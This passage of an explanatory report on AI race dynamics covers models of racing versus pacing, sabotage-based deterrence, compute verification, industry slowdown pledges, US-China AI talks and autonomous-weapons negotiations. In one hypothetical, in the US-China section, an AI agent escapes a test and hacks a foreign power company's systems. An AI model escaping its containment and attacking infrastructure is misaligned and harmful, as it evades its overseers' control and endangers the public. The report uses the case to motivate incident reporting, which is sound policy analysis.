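Even a risk above 5 per cent does not guarantee that the firms will pace, because each must also expect the other to do so. If a rival races regardless, a firm that paces gives up $(1 - g)\alpha$ of its own growth while the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, racing remains a stable outcome until the risk reaches $(1 - g)\alpha$, or 15 per cent a year. Between 5 and 15 per cent, the firms could settle on either racing or pacing, as in a trust dilemma. Above 15 per cent, they can no longer settle on racing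 forever, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

A leader can gain in this way because the danger depends on the most capable AI in existence. If the leader slows down, everyone is safer until the rival catches up. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, a developer that waits only lets its rival take the same gamble. This difference explains most of the disagreement about whether a greater danger makes competitors more careful.

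The firms can also wait too long to agree to a pause. An AI that is already ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause, so the firms would have to give up growth and still bear the risk while the research caught up. If the research is too far behind, they prefer to race. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before AI becomes very dangerous than afterwards.

Fudenberg and Koh's model fits today's AI companies better, because they can see and respond to each other's releases, and the company in second place still has customers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* would better describe two governments that each believed the other was months away from building a superintelligence that would settle the balance of power. Persuading governments that coming first would not bring dominance could therefore do as much to prevent a race as persuading them that AI is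 dangerous.

### Why hidden progress makes cooperation harder

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, over much of the range in which pacing is possible, firms sustain it by threatening to race if either breaks the agreement. The threat is weaker if each firm sees the other's progress only when it releases a model. A firm that cheated could race until its next release and build a lead that its rival could not remove. If $g$ is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead would equal three months of development at full speed.

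With the same values for profits as before and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay before a rival's progress is visible |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | Almost 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

When the danger is barely great enough to justify pacing, each firm needs to know almost immediately what the other is developing. Secrecy matters less when the danger is much greater, because even a firm that cheated successfully would expect to lose in the end. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could learn of each other's work sooner by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company to track its unreleased models.

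This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But the teams in that model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond later, so they can use the information only to judge how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to catch a cheat and retaliate. An evaluator might help companies catch cheats without encouraging more risk-taking by reporting whether a company had kept to the agreed pace, but not how capable its best model was.

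### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that does not trust its rival could threaten it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a policy they called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no state would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would begin with secret sabotage or open cyberattacks and would bomb data centres only as a last resort.

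The policy's great advantage is that it does not require rivals to trust each other or sign a treaty. It could also give researchers time to make AI safer and diplomats time to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that sabotage would cost a state much less than an all-out race and be less likely to fail.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the policy could work for long. Sabotaging data centres could slow AI down but probably not stop it, because researchers could still find better algorithms and engineers could still design better chips. Developers might eventually be able to build more advanced AI with many small, scattered computers instead of a few large data centres.

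Rivals may also struggle to do enough damage without bombs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had severe effects, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. An advanced AI project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. If cyberattacks and secret sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start a nuclear war.

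Deterrence by sabotage works only while AI projects are easy to destroy, unlike nuclear deterrence, which is most stable when each side's weapons are hard to destroy. A company that protects its models from thieves and terrorists could therefore make sabotage harder and weaken deterrence without meaning to.

A government might also wrongly believe that its rival was training a dangerous model in a particular building, especially if the rival had begun to hide its work. Both governments would have to know in advance which projects would provoke an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the policy works only if leaders already believe in it, and that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, keeps changing. A project that seemed harmless when governments agreed on a limit might look threatening two years later.

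They do not reject the policy, because an AI race would also make nuclear war more likely and they cannot tell which danger is greater. Rendall and colleagues, for example, think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Other critics, such as Wildeford and Delaney in their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are more dismissive. The threat of sabotage is most useful as an emergency measure to gain time, and governments would need to use that time to agree on something more stable.

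### How to check a limit on AI development

Any agreement to slow down must limit something inspectors can measure, but nobody has a test for dangerous AI like the neutron test inspectors used on Soviet missiles. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz say this work does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

It would be easier to limit the computing power that developers use. The most advanced AI may continue to need large data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect to be fairly easy to monitor. But inspectors could know where a data centre is without knowing whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They would need a way to tell the difference without learning secrets that could help a rival, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a central research challenge.

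Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power used to train a model, as better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given capability. If that amount halved every year, then after three years a developer would need only an eighth of the original computing power to build a model the limit was meant to prevent. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller data centres.

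Inspectors must also work quickly. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a check once a year would be enough if racing carried a 10 per cent yearly risk of disaster, but not if the risk were 5.5 per cent. Real inspectors would not know the risk, so continuous monitoring would be safer.

Finally, a state that broke the agreement would have to lose more than it gained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for achieving this and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions might deter a government that wanted a somewhat richer economy, but they would be much less likely to deter one that expected superintelligence to let it dominate the countries imposing them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise warns that verification may slow a race but become unstable near the end, when a competitor could break the agreement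 and win. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would help, because a state would then have less to gain by breaking the agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons despite being enemies, so hostility alone does not make a treaty impossible. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. AI can also change greatly during a long negotiation. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. These could help states trust each other, but they would not stop a state from racing.

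### Calls for a slower pace

People in the AI industry have become more willing to call for a joint slowdown. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to Roussel and colleagues, but companies have since trained far more powerful systems. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

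In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down. This is a more modest request than an immediate pause. The letter does not oblige the government or the signatories' employers to do anything.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported a slower pace.

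The two promises concern openness, and neither company promised to develop AI more slowly. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its earlier commitment to pause. Still, embedded evaluators could provide what Fudenberg and Koh's firms need, if the evaluators can tell somebody outside the company what they find. If they could report only to the company's managers, rivals would have no more reason to trust the company than before.

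Critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. This worry is reasonable because a limit that kept newcomers from catching up would also preserve the leaders' position. But it applies more to badly designed limits than to slowing down, and the leaders would give up growth too.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

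The accord could still make companies more careful if auditors found problems that managers had missed or ignored. It would do less to end a race, because a company could satisfy its auditor and still develop AI as fast as possible. No Chinese company signed it, so it also gives the American government no assurance about China.

### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

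The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and hacked into a Chinese power company's systems. China might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. If China believed it, an early warning from Washington could prevent that.

A government has to know about an incident before it can give such a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both countries would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

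The governments left most of this open in September. The Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the meeting due by November took place.

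The two countries have therefore committed themselves to talk and to set up a channel, but not to slow down, limit any weapon or admit inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that this might be close to the most their relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model most often predicts a race in that situation. Even so, regular talks could help each side judge whether the other intends to race, which is the main uncertainty in a trust dilemma.

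### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible new instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on states to negotiate a binding protocol based on these elements within a year.

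The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

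The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, at the UN General Assembly a month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations.

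For now, the conference's decision does not require any country to give up autonomous weapons or keep a person in control of them. The laws of war still apply, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, whatever weapons they use. These laws restrict how an army may use autonomous weapons, but not how many it may build.

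The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ban on weapons that target people would make it harder for a government to openly build a drone force that could carry out a massacre. A ban on unpredictable weapons could reduce the danger of accidental clashes. But talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require consensus, and Human Rights Watch says some states have used this rule to block progress. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could avoid this obstacle, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

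Even countries that joined an agreement to hold back would find it hard to check on one another, because an army might be able to let its drones act without human approval just by updating their software.
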